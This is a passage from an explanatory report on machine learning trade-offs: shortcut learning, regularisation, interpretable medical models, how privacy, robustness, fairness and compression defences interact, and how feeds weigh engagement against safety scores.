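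More data made the networks more robust in Scenario A and less robust in Scenario B. Accuracy on data from the training environments rises in both scenarios, so a team that measures only this cannot tell them apart. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the data can act as regularisation in Scenario B. This is risky if the team does not know which scenario applies, because the same limit would keep a Scenario A network relying on the shortcut.

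More varied environments are a better remedy for a simple shortcut. In the bird example, suppose that new locations raise the spurious model's excess loss from 0.30 to 0.50 bits. The robust model would then become the preferred one at 4,500 examples instead of 9,000. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining (earlier training on broad data) also helps by making complex patterns easier to learn.

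### When the shortcut almost always works

The crossing point moves far away if the shortcut has hardly any exceptions, because the difference in excess loss is then close to zero. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a similar result about training. In its setting, each input is a long list of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, and the third value serves as the shortcut because it agrees with the label in most examples.

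They considered a two-layer network and let the share of exceptions shrink towards zero as the inputs became longer. Gradient descent learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, learning slows down and the true rule remains suppressed. With as many examples as it would take to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. (The next section covers what happens when the exceptions belong to particular groups of people.)

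Results may be better when the share of exceptions stays constant. LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network then eventually learns the true rule but keeps the shortcut in a separate part. The network can therefore learn the reliable pattern without replacing the spurious one, as in the gradual changeovers that Marty and colleagues saw.

### Penalties on coefficients

Designers often add a penalty on the size of a model's coefficients, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. The L2 or ridge penalty adds up the squares of the coefficients, and the L1 or lasso penalty adds up their absolute values. Both favour small coefficients, but a model with small coefficients does not necessarily use reliable patterns.

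In an invented example with an L2 penalty, the quantity to predict equals a reliable input x. A spurious input y has a correlation of 0.8 with x, and both inputs have a variance of 1. The model predicts ax + by, and training on unlimited data sets a and b to minimise the average squared error plus λ(a² + b²).

| Penalty λ | Coefficient on reliable input | Coefficient on spurious input |
|---|---|---|
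| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

With no penalty, the model does not use the spurious input. With a moderate penalty it does, because squaring penalises one large coefficient more than two smaller ones that have nearly the same combined effect. A very large penalty removes both inputs. Reliance on the spurious input peaks at a penalty strength of λ = 0.6.

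Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved that the same rise in spurious reliance occurs with many inputs and limited, noisy data. To measure reliance on, for example, an image's background, they put a different object in front of it and checked whether the model's output still followed the original label. They found that, on average, a linear model has no such reliance if it is trained without a penalty and with enough data to determine its coefficients. They also found that the penalty with the lowest error on new data from the same source lies in the range where spurious reliance still rises with the penalty.

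A team that sets λ by ordinary held-out accuracy will therefore tend to choose a model that uses the background. The penalty lowers the error by dampening noise, and the background helps prediction as long as it appears with the usual objects. Only a test that shows objects without their usual backgrounds would reveal the harm. The proof requires conditions including normally distributed inputs and plenty of data relative to the number of inputs, but experiments on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks showed similar behaviour.

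Removing the penalty worked in this setting because the background adds no information about the label beyond what the object provides, so training for accuracy alone does not reward using it. In Scenario B of the digit experiment, colour and watermark did add information, so removing the penalty would not have protected the network.

Setting λ to zero also fails to remove simplicity bias in models with far more parameters than examples. Bombari and Mondelli studied one such model, in which inputs pass through a fixed random layer and only the last layer is trained. With no explicit penalty, it behaves like a linear model with a positive penalty. A two-layer neural network likewise continued to rely on spurious patterns at penalties close to zero.

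### Penalties that remove the wrong thing

Designers might hope that a stronger or more selective penalty would remove a shortcut that moderate penalties let in. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) tested several penalties on models with three kinds of input: known causes of the outcome, unknown causes and shortcuts. The L1 and L2 penalties applied only to unknown causes and shortcuts, because designers cannot tell those two apart.

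On synthetic data, the penalties removed a shortcut that only duplicated known causes, because the model could get the same information from those causes without being penalised. The L1 and L2 penalties failed when the shortcut overlapped with unknown causes or was a noisy copy of the outcome.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent unknown causes and the shortcut tracks that sum exactly, with all three inputs scaled to the same spread. Using the two causes takes two coefficients of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. Using the shortcut takes one coefficient of 1.41, so L1 favours the shortcut alone. The L2 penalty is the same for both options, but it halves if the model uses all three inputs, with coefficients of 0.5 for each cause and 0.71 for the shortcut. L2 therefore favours using the causes and the shortcut together. Hong and colleagues observed both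 results.

They also derived a guarantee that an L2 penalty never increases the coefficient on a shortcut. This cannot be right as stated, because in the example with x and y an L2 penalty raises that coefficient from 0 to 0.25. Their proof shows only that the penalty shrinks certain combinations of coefficients, not that it shrinks each one. They also found in their experiments that an L2 penalty could increase the model's dependence on a shortcut that overlapped with unknown causes.

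Stronger penalties can suppress genuine causes along with the shortcut. Hong and colleagues saw signs of this in a model that predicted whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, using negation words such as "not" as a shortcut. Penalties above 0.01 reduced the model's reliance on those words but also made its predictions worse.

The results were better on coloured digits whose colours matched the labels in training and were reversed in the test. Raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 increased the AUC by nearly 0.9. AUC measures ranking accuracy, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and anything lower is worse than guessing. The penalty's success therefore depends on how the inputs overlap, which a designer may not know.

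One penalty, which is larger for inputs with smaller estimated causal effects, succeeded in all three synthetic tests. However, the researchers had set the effect of the shortcut to 0.001 and the effects of the other inputs to 1, so these values already identified which input to remove. The other penalties were less useful in a neural network, where they failed even on the shortcut that duplicated known causes.

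### Does the measure of simplicity matter?

Part of the problem may be that L1 and L2 measure the size of coefficients rather than the information in them. A small coefficient with many decimal places can store a lot of detail about the training data. Abudy and colleagues compared these penalties with MDL on small artificial languages, such as strings of correctly matched brackets. They started with networks that already solved each task perfectly and checked whether further optimisation would preserve the solution.

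With MDL, the networks stayed at or near the perfect solution. For strings with one kind of bracket, loss on the test data was 0.1% above the optimum with MDL, 7.5% with L1, 10.7% with L2 and 15.1% with no penalty, only a cap on network size. For a toy fragment of English, the corresponding figures were 2.0%, 12.6%, 21.0% and 39.4%.

MDL did not always keep the perfect network. For strings with two kinds of bracket, it replaced a 579-bit network with a 327-bit one that needed about 9 more bits to encode the training data. This reduced the total by more than 240 bits, but the smaller network was slightly wrong, with a test loss 2.0% above the optimum.

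These results support MDL where the correct rule is short. The experiments did not include a shortcut shorter than the correct rule, and the bird example implies that MDL would fail in that case. MDL is also difficult to use in large networks, because the number of bits changes in jumps and gradient descent cannot minimise it. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the best.

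### Large learning rates

Raising the learning rate, which is the size of the step that gradient descent takes at each update, can also make a network simpler without a penalty term. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at many learning rates on data with planted shortcuts. Higher learning rates made the networks more accurate on test data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The networks were also more compressible, so the researchers could delete more neurons with less loss of accuracy.

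The effect appeared in several kinds of network, including a transformer trained on photographs of celebrities, and the researchers found related effects on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million images. Large learning rates produced robustness and compressibility together at least as well as the alternatives they tried, including L1 and L2 penalties. Combining those penalties with a large learning rate sometimes helped further. Training breaks down if the learning rate is too large.

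In the explanation that Barsbey and colleagues propose, a network learns the shortcut first, whatever the learning rate. A high learning rate then quickly makes its predictions more confident, including the wrong ones on examples that contradict the shortcut. The usual loss function penalises confident mistakes heavily, so these few examples come to dominate the updates and push the network away from the shortcut.

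The effect can be strong. Suppose 2.5% of the training examples contradict the shortcut. If the network follows the shortcut with 70% confidence, the loss is 1.74 bits on each of those examples and 0.51 bits on each of the others, so the contradicting examples contribute about 8% of the total loss. At 99% confidence, the losses are 6.64 and 0.0145 bits, and the contradicting examples contribute about 92% of the total.

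The networks with the best accuracy on the shortcut-free tests were also those in which contradicting examples had at some point made up the largest share of the loss. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, and Barsbey and colleagues describe their work as far from a complete account. Their planted-shortcut datasets also resemble Scenario A, because the reliable pattern predicts every training label and the shortcut does not. Results on these datasets do not show that a large learning rate would help when the unreliable pattern is more accurate.

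A more compressible network can rely less on a simple shortcut because the two kinds of simplicity are different. Compressibility depends on how many neurons the finished network needs, while the simplicity of a shortcut, as Marty and colleagues use the term, depends on how many examples it takes to learn.

### Patterns that people can read

Some harmful patterns are simple and also accurate on all the available data, so neither objective penalises them. The best-known case involves models that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, and the main research paper on it is *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015). One model, a set of readable rules, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were at lower risk of dying.

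The pattern was real. Caruana (2017) explains that people with asthma often went to a doctor sooner and that hospitals regarded them as very high-risk, treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care, so they died less often than other patients. But according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the plan was to treat low-risk patients outside hospital. A hospital that followed the model could have withheld the treatment that kept their risk low.

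The team had also trained a neural network, which was accurate on test data and had probably learned the same pattern. They decided not to use it. Caruana reasoned that even if they removed the asthma problem, the network might contain other bad patterns that the rules had not revealed.

No value of λ would have solved this problem. The rule "asthma lowers risk" takes few bits to state and shortens the encoding of the labels, so a model chosen by MDL would tend to include it. More records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the rule. Data on asthma patients' risk without the extra treatment would have corrected it, but collecting that data would have meant withholding care, which Caruana calls unethical.

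A model that doctors could read, together with medical knowledge that was not in the dataset, exposed the pattern. Caruana and colleagues used generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input, and sometimes from pairs of inputs, so a person can plot and inspect each contribution. According to *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), the pneumonia model had 46 inputs and reproduced the asthma pattern.

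People can also edit a model of this kind directly. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), the people editing the model changed it so that asthma by itself no longer raised or lowered the predicted risk. They call the edit conservative because patients with asthma should arguably have a higher predicted risk than others. Their model also predicted a lower risk for patients over 100 than for slightly younger ones, without robust evidence for the difference.

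Whether such a pattern needs repair depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unedited model is good for health insurers, because they want to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care, which includes aggressive treatment for asthma. The same predictions become unsafe when a hospital uses them to decide who gets that care.

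Readability is therefore a separate way to remove spurious patterns, with its own weaknesses. A reader has to recognise that a pattern is wrong, which was easier with asthma than it would be with an unfamiliar laboratory measurement. Editing one input's contribution may also leave part of the pattern in place if a related input, such as asthma medication, carries the same information. The evidence is mainly striking cases reported by people who favour readable models. These cases show that readers can catch a dangerous pattern before anyone uses the model, but not how many such patterns they miss.

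## Accuracy plus privacy, robustness, fairness or compression

A hospital that trains a model on patient records may want accurate and readable predictions. It may also want the model to keep the records private, resist tampering, work equally well for different groups of patients and fit on a cheap device. Researchers have developed methods for each of these aims, but a method that serves one can also change a property that nobody was optimising.

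In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed these effects, comparing seven methods, which they call defences, with eight possible harms, which they call risks. One defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. One risk is membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. That can reveal a diagnosis if everyone in the data has the same illness.

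Adversarial training makes membership inference easier. The survey calls this an unintended interaction, but in the first section's terms it is a side effect, because no objective includes the attacker's chance of success. The survey lists 14 of its 56 pairs of defence and risk as unexplored, so a way to predict such effects would be useful.

### Overfitting and memorisation

Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie these effects. A model overfits when it is more accurate on its training data than on new data. It memorises a record when it needs that record in the training data to get its label right:

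memorisation = P(correct label, record included) − P(correct label, record left out)

In an invented example, models trained with one patient's record predict her outcome correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 30% of the time. The difference gives her record a memorisation score of 0.65. A typical patient's record might score 0.01, because the model can learn the same pattern from many similar records. Models therefore tend to memorise unusual records, and a method that reduces memorisation can make a model less accurate on unusual cases.

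The survey identifies eight factors that influence overfitting or memorisation. It records which factors rise or fall as each defence becomes more effective, and whether each risk grows or shrinks as a factor rises. A defence is expected to increase a risk if its effectiveness and the risk both rise with a factor, and to reduce the risk if one rises and the other falls.

Adversarial training and membership inference have six factors in common:

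| Factor | Effective adversarial training goes with | Easy membership inference goes with | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | more | less | lower |
| Rare classes | fewer | more | lower |
| Use of stable patterns | more | less | lower |
| Distance of training records from the decision boundary | more | less | lower |
| Difference in behaviour between training records and others | more | more | higher |
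| Model capacity | more | more | higher |

Four of the six factors suggest a lower risk, but the risk actually rises. The guideline gives the right answer only because experts can decide which factor dominates. Duddu and colleagues choose the difference in behaviour, because most inference attacks exploit it directly. The first two rows also deserve less weight, since adding the defence does not change the amount of data or the number of rare classes. Still, relying on judgement in this way makes it easier to explain a known result than to predict a new one.

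The guideline matches most of the published results in the survey, but this is a weak test because its factors and their directions come from the same literature. Duddu and colleagues also tested two new predictions on census data. They chose these predictions because they already had convenient code for the attacks and defences.

Researchers predicted that training for fairness would make it harder to reconstruct a person's data from the model's output, but only when the model had few inputs. With 10 inputs, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95. With 20 or 30 inputs, the error hardly changed.

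They also predicted that publishing explanations of a model's decisions would reveal facts about its training data. An attacker tried to tell from the explanations whether women made up 50% or 10% of the records. With one explanation method, the attacker's accuracy rose from 48% for the smallest network to 70% for the largest, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The survey also reports that more inputs reduce this leak, but its figures only partly support the claim. With the same explanation method, the attacker's accuracy fell from 81% with 15 inputs to 50% with 35. However, the 70% for the largest network comes from a test with all 42 inputs, so the leak seems to have grown again between 35 and 42.

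Two successful predictions out of 14 unexplored pairs are encouraging but weak evidence. The guideline also does not cover how privacy or adversarial training affects discrimination, because its factor for rare cases describes classes of outcome, not groups of people. Evidence on those effects has to come from experiments.

### Privacy noise and small groups

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ, so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

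The usual method for training such a network changes gradient descent in two ways. It first clips each example's gradient, shortening it if it is longer than a fixed limit. It then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients to make it hard to tell whether a particular example contributed.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that differentially private training reduces accuracy more for small groups. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500, and compared its accuracy on 8s with its accuracy on 2s, which remained common.

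| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Private (ε = 6.23) | 77% | 98% |

A batch of 256 examples contained only two or three 8s. In ordinary training, the 8s' large gradients made up for their rarity. Early on, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of 1 removed this advantage, and the noise could then outweigh the 8s' remaining contribution. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on 8s to 93%, so most of the loss occurred only with noise added.

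*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) measures the damage with a formula from Esipova and colleagues. The paper defines a group's loss as its accuracy without privacy minus its average accuracy with privacy. The loss here is 20 points for 8s and 1 point for 2s, a gap of 19 points. This gap could be hard to see in overall accuracy. If 8s were as rare in use as in training, about 0.9% of digits, their 20-point loss would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

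Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern on more realistic tasks. In one, a network trained on 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people classified faces by gender. Privacy reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. In another, a network classified tweets as positive or negative, and privacy reduced accuracy much more for tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of the 61,000 examples.

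The loss of accuracy depended on more than a group's size. Reptiles were fairly rare in one set of nature photographs, but the private model still recognised them well. Groups that the ordinary model already classified less accurately tended to lose the most.

### Compression and difficult images

Compression can also lower accuracy on a small part of the data while barely changing average accuracy. Pruning, one form of compression, sets many of a network's parameters to zero, which leaves the network less capacity to memorise unusual cases.

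Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For each class, they tested whether accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the most common prediction of the pruned networks differed from that of the unpruned ones.

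| Parameters removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with an unusual change | Images with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The test had a significance threshold of 5%, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would show a significant effect by chance. The 68 classes at the lightest level of pruning are therefore weak evidence of unequal effects, but the 637 at the heaviest level are far more than chance would produce. Fewer classes did worse than average than did better, but their losses were larger than the others' gains.

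Many of the affected images were already difficult. Unpruned networks classified about 40% of them correctly, against 77% of all test images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label. For the other images, both figures were 9%. Some of the apparent damage may therefore be disagreement with a bad label. Hooker and colleagues interpret the results as a loss of accuracy on rare cases, but the study with people is more direct evidence that the images were hard or ambiguous.

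The harm also depends on the compression method and the task. Quantisation keeps all the parameters but stores them less precisely. The most aggressive version in the study affected 119 classes and left overall accuracy at 76.5%. In a simpler image dataset, pruning had an unusual effect on only two of the ten classes, even with 90% of parameters removed.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that pruning and lower precision might limit unintended effects, because reducing a model's capacity leaves less room for memorisation. The ImageNet results are a reason to check accuracy on difficult cases before using either method.

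### Robustness and membership

Adversarial training can weaken privacy by increasing memorisation. For each training example, it searches for the small alteration that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model to give the right answer despite that alteration. The model must therefore fit a neighbourhood around each example instead of a single point. It may learn to resist alterations better near its training examples than near new ones, and an attacker can use that difference to infer whether an example was in the training set.

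In an invented example, a model correctly classifies 99% of its training records and 93% of other records. An attacker guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. If half of the records the attacker tests were in the training data, the attacker is right (99 + 7) / 2 = 53% of the time, barely better than chance. If the attacker alters the records first, and the model then correctly classifies 90% of the training records but only 50% of the others, the attacker is right (90 + 50) / 2 = 70% of the time.

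The main study of this effect is *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019). It used the conventional attack, which relies on the model's confidence in unaltered inputs, and introduced two attacks that exploit the properties of robust training. All six robust training methods it tested made membership inference easier than ordinary training did. The leak was related to how well robustness carried over to new data, how large an alteration the model had to resist, and the model's capacity.

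More training data may ease the conflict between robustness and privacy. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof by Hayes and colleagues that it reduces overfitting in adversarial training, and with it the risk of membership inference. A team that cannot collect more data may have to choose how much robustness to give up for privacy.

### Clearer gradients

According to the survey, adversarial training also makes the gradients of a model's output with respect to its inputs easier to interpret, which suggests that robustness and transparency may support each other. These gradients show how much a small change to each input would change the prediction. For an image classifier, they give a map of the pixels that matter.

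A linear model, whose gradient is its coefficients, illustrates one reason this could happen. An attacker who can change every input by 0.1 can lower the model's score by 0.1 times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 pixels on a bird have coefficients of 0.3 and 1,000 background pixels have coefficients of 0.01. The attacker can lower the score by 0.6 by changing the bird pixels and by 1.0 by changing the background pixels. Adversarial training therefore strongly favours shrinking the many small coefficients, which leaves a clearer outline of the bird in the gradient. For a linear model, adversarial training works much like the L1 penalty in the previous section.

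Duddu and colleagues report that clearer gradients also help attackers reconstruct training data, so a change that helps a doctor check a prediction can make it easier for someone else to recover a patient's record.

### Unequal accuracy in balanced data

In the privacy experiments, the groups that lost most were usually small, but making groups equal in size may not prevent such gaps. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, found that performance gaps can widen even when groups are the same size and group membership does not predict the label, which they attribute to simplicity bias.

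They first trained a separate model on each group and recorded the difference in accuracy, d₁. They then trained one model on both groups and recorded the difference again, d₂. The amplification factor is

k = d₂ / d₁

In an invented example, separate models reach 95% and 85%, and a joint model reaches 94% and 82%. The gap grows from 10 points to 12, so k = 1.2. A value above 1 means joint training widens the gap.

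Bell and Sagun created groups of different difficulty by combining easy and hard pairs of image classes into single tasks. Across 30 such tasks, ResNet-18, a widely used image network, had k = 1.19 ± 0.12, while LeNet, an older and smaller network, had k = 0.84 ± 0.04. LeNet's lower k is not necessarily better, because simpler models like it were less accurate overall and may have done poorly on every group.

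The researchers then trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from photographs of faces, using the same number of images and the same age distribution for each racial group. The model was least accurate on people whom annotators had labelled as black. Joint training widened the gap between this group and all but one of the others, but narrowed the gaps between people labelled as white and the other groups.

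Balancing the data therefore did not guarantee equal performance. Adding images of people labelled as black until that group was about 1.6 times the size of each other group reduced its disadvantage. Keeping the data balanced but making that group's images twice as likely to appear in a batch also reduced the gap, but by less.

The widening is easier to establish than its cause. Amplification was highest early in training, which fits simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simpler functions first. But weight decay, an L2 penalty that should strengthen this bias, had almost no effect. A penalty on the model's gradients brought k below 1 at every setting tested. Bell and Sagun call for more research on how these penalties interact.

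### Combining defences

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a team cannot simply protect privacy and also give a struggling group more weight in training, because the privacy guarantee assumes a limit on each example's influence. That limit no longer holds if some examples count more than others.

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, developed Def\Con, a procedure for spotting such problems before training. Under an earlier rule, two defences were compatible if and only if they acted at different stages (on the data before training, on the training itself, or on the finished model). Def\Con also checks whether the later defence would undo the earlier one's changes or remove a weakness that the earlier one relies on.

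Watermarking and adversarial training can conflict even though they act at different stages. To watermark a model, a company can add training examples with a secret pattern that causes an unusual response, then use that response to recognise a stolen copy. Adversarial training, which happens at a later stage, suppresses the influence of such patterns and may remove the watermark. Some methods that identify a stolen model from its behaviour after training survive because they do not depend on a planted pattern.

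The researchers checked both approaches against eight combinations from earlier work and 30 that they tested themselves. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on compatible and incompatible combinations, so guessing would score 50%.

| Approach | Eight known combinations | 30 new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Different stages only | 40% | 36% |
| Def\Con | 90% | 86% |

The older rule did worse than guessing. Def\Con is a large improvement, although the tests used only classifiers. It also has a narrower scope than the earlier survey, because two defences can both remain effective together while one of them increases a risk that neither addresses. For example, adversarial training increases the risk of membership inference.

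The research group at Aalto University brought this work together in June 2026. Aalto University's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026) describes three kinds of unintended interaction:

- A defence can raise or lower a risk that it was not meant to address.
- Two defences can weaken each other.
- Attackers can cooperate, so that one attack makes another more effective.

Def\Con was right about seven of the eight known combinations and 27 of the 30 new ones. The group also reports combining three defences effectively, and says it is the first to do so.

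The newest part of the work is about cooperation between attackers. Someone who can tamper with the training data may add misleading records that make the model memorise more, which helps another attacker infer who is in the data. Attackers can also cooperate after training if one obtains information that another needs. A defence that seems adequate against each attacker alone may therefore fail against them together. The group has a guideline for predicting such cooperation from the factors or knowledge that the attacks share, and tested it on five new cases.

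### Conflicts between measures of fairness

So far, fairness has meant similar accuracy for different groups, but there are many other measures, and some are incompatible with each other. Suppose a bank considers 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B would repay a loan. In both groups, the bank's model approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not.

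| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved and would not repay | 5 | 8 |
| Approval rate | 45% | 24% |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 89% | 67% |

The model treats equally qualified applicants alike. But because a smaller share of group B repays, the model approves group B at a much lower rate, and those it approves are less likely to repay than approved applicants in group A. Even a perfect model, which approved exactly those who would repay, would approve 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

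This is an instance of an impossibility theorem. When the true rates differ between groups, no model can equalise the approval rates, the error rates and the meaning of a prediction all at once. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes* (Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) examines how strongly such fairness measures conflict in practice, using five datasets and three kinds of model. It scores each conflict by how much of the achievable trade-off between accuracy and one measure is lost when the search optimises another measure instead, with zero meaning no conflict.

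The results depended heavily on the data. For law school admissions, three measures of equality between groups did not conflict with each other, but all three conflicted with a measure of whether similar individuals receive similar decisions, with conflict scores from 0.18 to 0.23. At similar error, a model chosen for equality between groups accepted 13% of Black applicants, while one chosen for similar treatment of individuals accepted 8%.

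In some cases the scores were negative. With one type of model on data about criminal reoffending, optimising a different fairness measure improved the intended one more than optimising it directly. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the measures may interact while the search looks for good model settings. (A later section covers how to choose among such models.)

The amount of accuracy lost by training for fairness also varies. In the survey's census experiment, accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. Chowdhry, Aishwaryaprajna and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Trade-offs in Fairness and Accuracy*, used a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. Their ordinary model was 75% accurate and approved 81% of men and 69% of women. They then searched for models that were both accurate and fair to men and women, using six measures of fairness. For most of the measures, they found little or no loss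 of accuracy.

On five of the six measures, the most accurate models had gaps between men and women of no more than about two percentage points, which the researchers considered insignificant. The exception was the rate at which the model wrongly approved people with bad credit, where the gap grew from zero to as much as seven points as accuracy rose from 70% to 72%.

These results come from a small dataset and a simple model. Chowdhry and colleagues also paired accuracy with one fairness measure at a time, so the study does not show that a single model can satisfy all five measures together.

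## How a social media feed combines engagement and safety scores

A social media feed has to trade off engagement against safety every time someone opens the app, because each visit brings new posts to rank. This happens even when the weights on the two scores stay the same for weeks. A bank or a hospital usually settles the trade-off between its objectives only once, when it chooses a model.

### From candidate posts to a finished feed

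Large platforms rank posts in roughly the same steps:

1. The platform gathers candidate posts.
2. Its models predict how likely the user is to take each of many actions on each post, such as liking it, commenting on it or reporting it.
3. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It lowers the scores of posts that it considers harmful, or removes those posts.
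5. It sorts the remaining posts by score and shows the ones at the top.

According to X's documentation, the candidate posts for a user's feed come from accounts the user follows and from a model that finds posts elsewhere on the platform. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent guide to X's code from August 2026, reports that X makes about sixty predictions for each post, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. The guide's author read the code with the help of AI. The scoring model evaluates each post separately from the other candidates, so X can store the scores and reuse them if the user refreshes the feed within three minutes.

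X then adjusts the totals. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps about 44%, so that one busy account does not fill the feed. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. X selects the top 50 posts, checks each one against its rules, and shows 35. The extra 15 replace any that fail the check.

Facebook applies safety measures at several steps. Its owner, Meta, says it leaves out posts flagged for breaking its rules when it gathers candidates for the feed. It later predicts whether each remaining post is problematic and combines that prediction with its others, which come from more than 100 models.

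### Subtracting, multiplying and removing

A platform can penalise a post by subtracting points, which takes the same amount from every post with the same predicted harm, or by using a multiplier, which takes away a share of the post's score. A post whose score is halved needs twice the engagement of a harmless post to rank level with it. Multipliers work only on positive scores, because halving a score of −0.20 gives −0.10, which moves the post up. X avoids this by first mapping all negative totals to a narrow range just above zero, without changing their order.

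Subtraction and multiplication both demote a post. A removal threshold is a constraint, so a post just below the limit loses none of its score. X can also cover a post with a warning that the user can tap to dismiss, a measure between demotion and removal.

X applies 26 more checks to posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow. Some of these checks use classifiers that catch as much spam as possible, so they also flag some posts that aren't spam. Such a mistake matters less when the user never asked to see the author's posts.

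### A photo, a war report and an insult

In an invented example, a feed ranks three posts by

score = P(like) + 30 × P(comment) − λ × P(harm)

where P(harm) is the predicted probability that the post is harmful.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(harm) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 − 0.01λ |
| War report | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.98 − 0.20λ |
| Insult | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 1.85 − 0.30λ |

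With no safety penalty, the insult ranks first because it attracts the most comments, even though it is the post the user is least likely to like. As λ rises, the war report falls below the photo at about 3.1, but the insult stays above the photo until 5.0 and above the report until 8.7.

A platform that gradually strengthens its safety penalty will therefore demote the news report before the insult. When the penalty is between 3.1 and 5.0, the report ranks last and the insult still ranks first.

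No value of λ puts the report first, because the report lies in a dent in the Pareto front. Showing the photo 60% of the time and the insult 40% of the time gives the same average engagement as the report, 0.98, with a predicted harm of 0.126 instead of 0.20, so the formula scores the mixture higher. Few editors would agree with that ranking, but the formula doesn't include how well a post informs people.

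Other rules can put the report first:

| Rule | Photo | Report | Insult | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 4 × P(harm) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.65 | Insult |
| Subtract 6 × P(harm) | 0.34 | −0.22 | 0.05 | Photo |
| Halve the score if P(harm) is above 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.925 | Report |
| Remove the post if P(harm) is above 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.98 | removed | Report |
| Remove the post if P(harm) is above 0.15 | 0.40 | removed | removed | Photo |

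The halving rule works because it starts abruptly at a P(harm) of 0.25, which lies between the values for the report and the insult. A smooth multiplier, such as (1 − P(harm)) raised to the power k, fails in the same way as subtraction. As k increases, the report falls below the photo at about 4.2, before it overtakes the insult at about 4.8, so no value of k ranks the report first.

An abrupt rule is sensitive to small errors. If the classifier gave the report a P(harm) of 0.26, the halving rule would cut its score to 0.49 and put the insult back in first place. A better classifier would help more than a different rule. If it recognised that the report was journalism and lowered P(harm) to 0.05, even simple subtraction would put the report first for any λ between about 3.5 and 14.5. (The next section covers what happens when a platform defines harm too vaguely for a classifier to make this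 distinction.)

The λ that a platform needs also depends on the weight for comments. Suppose λ is 3. If a comment has a weight of 5, the harmless photo scores 0.12, the report −0.37 and the insult −0.55, so the photo ranks first and the insult last. If the weight rises to 30 and λ stays at 3, the scores become 0.37, 0.38 and 0.95, and the insult ranks first. This is an interaction in the narrow sense, because a team can undo a safety measure just by changing how much comments count as engagement.

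### What X and Meta publish

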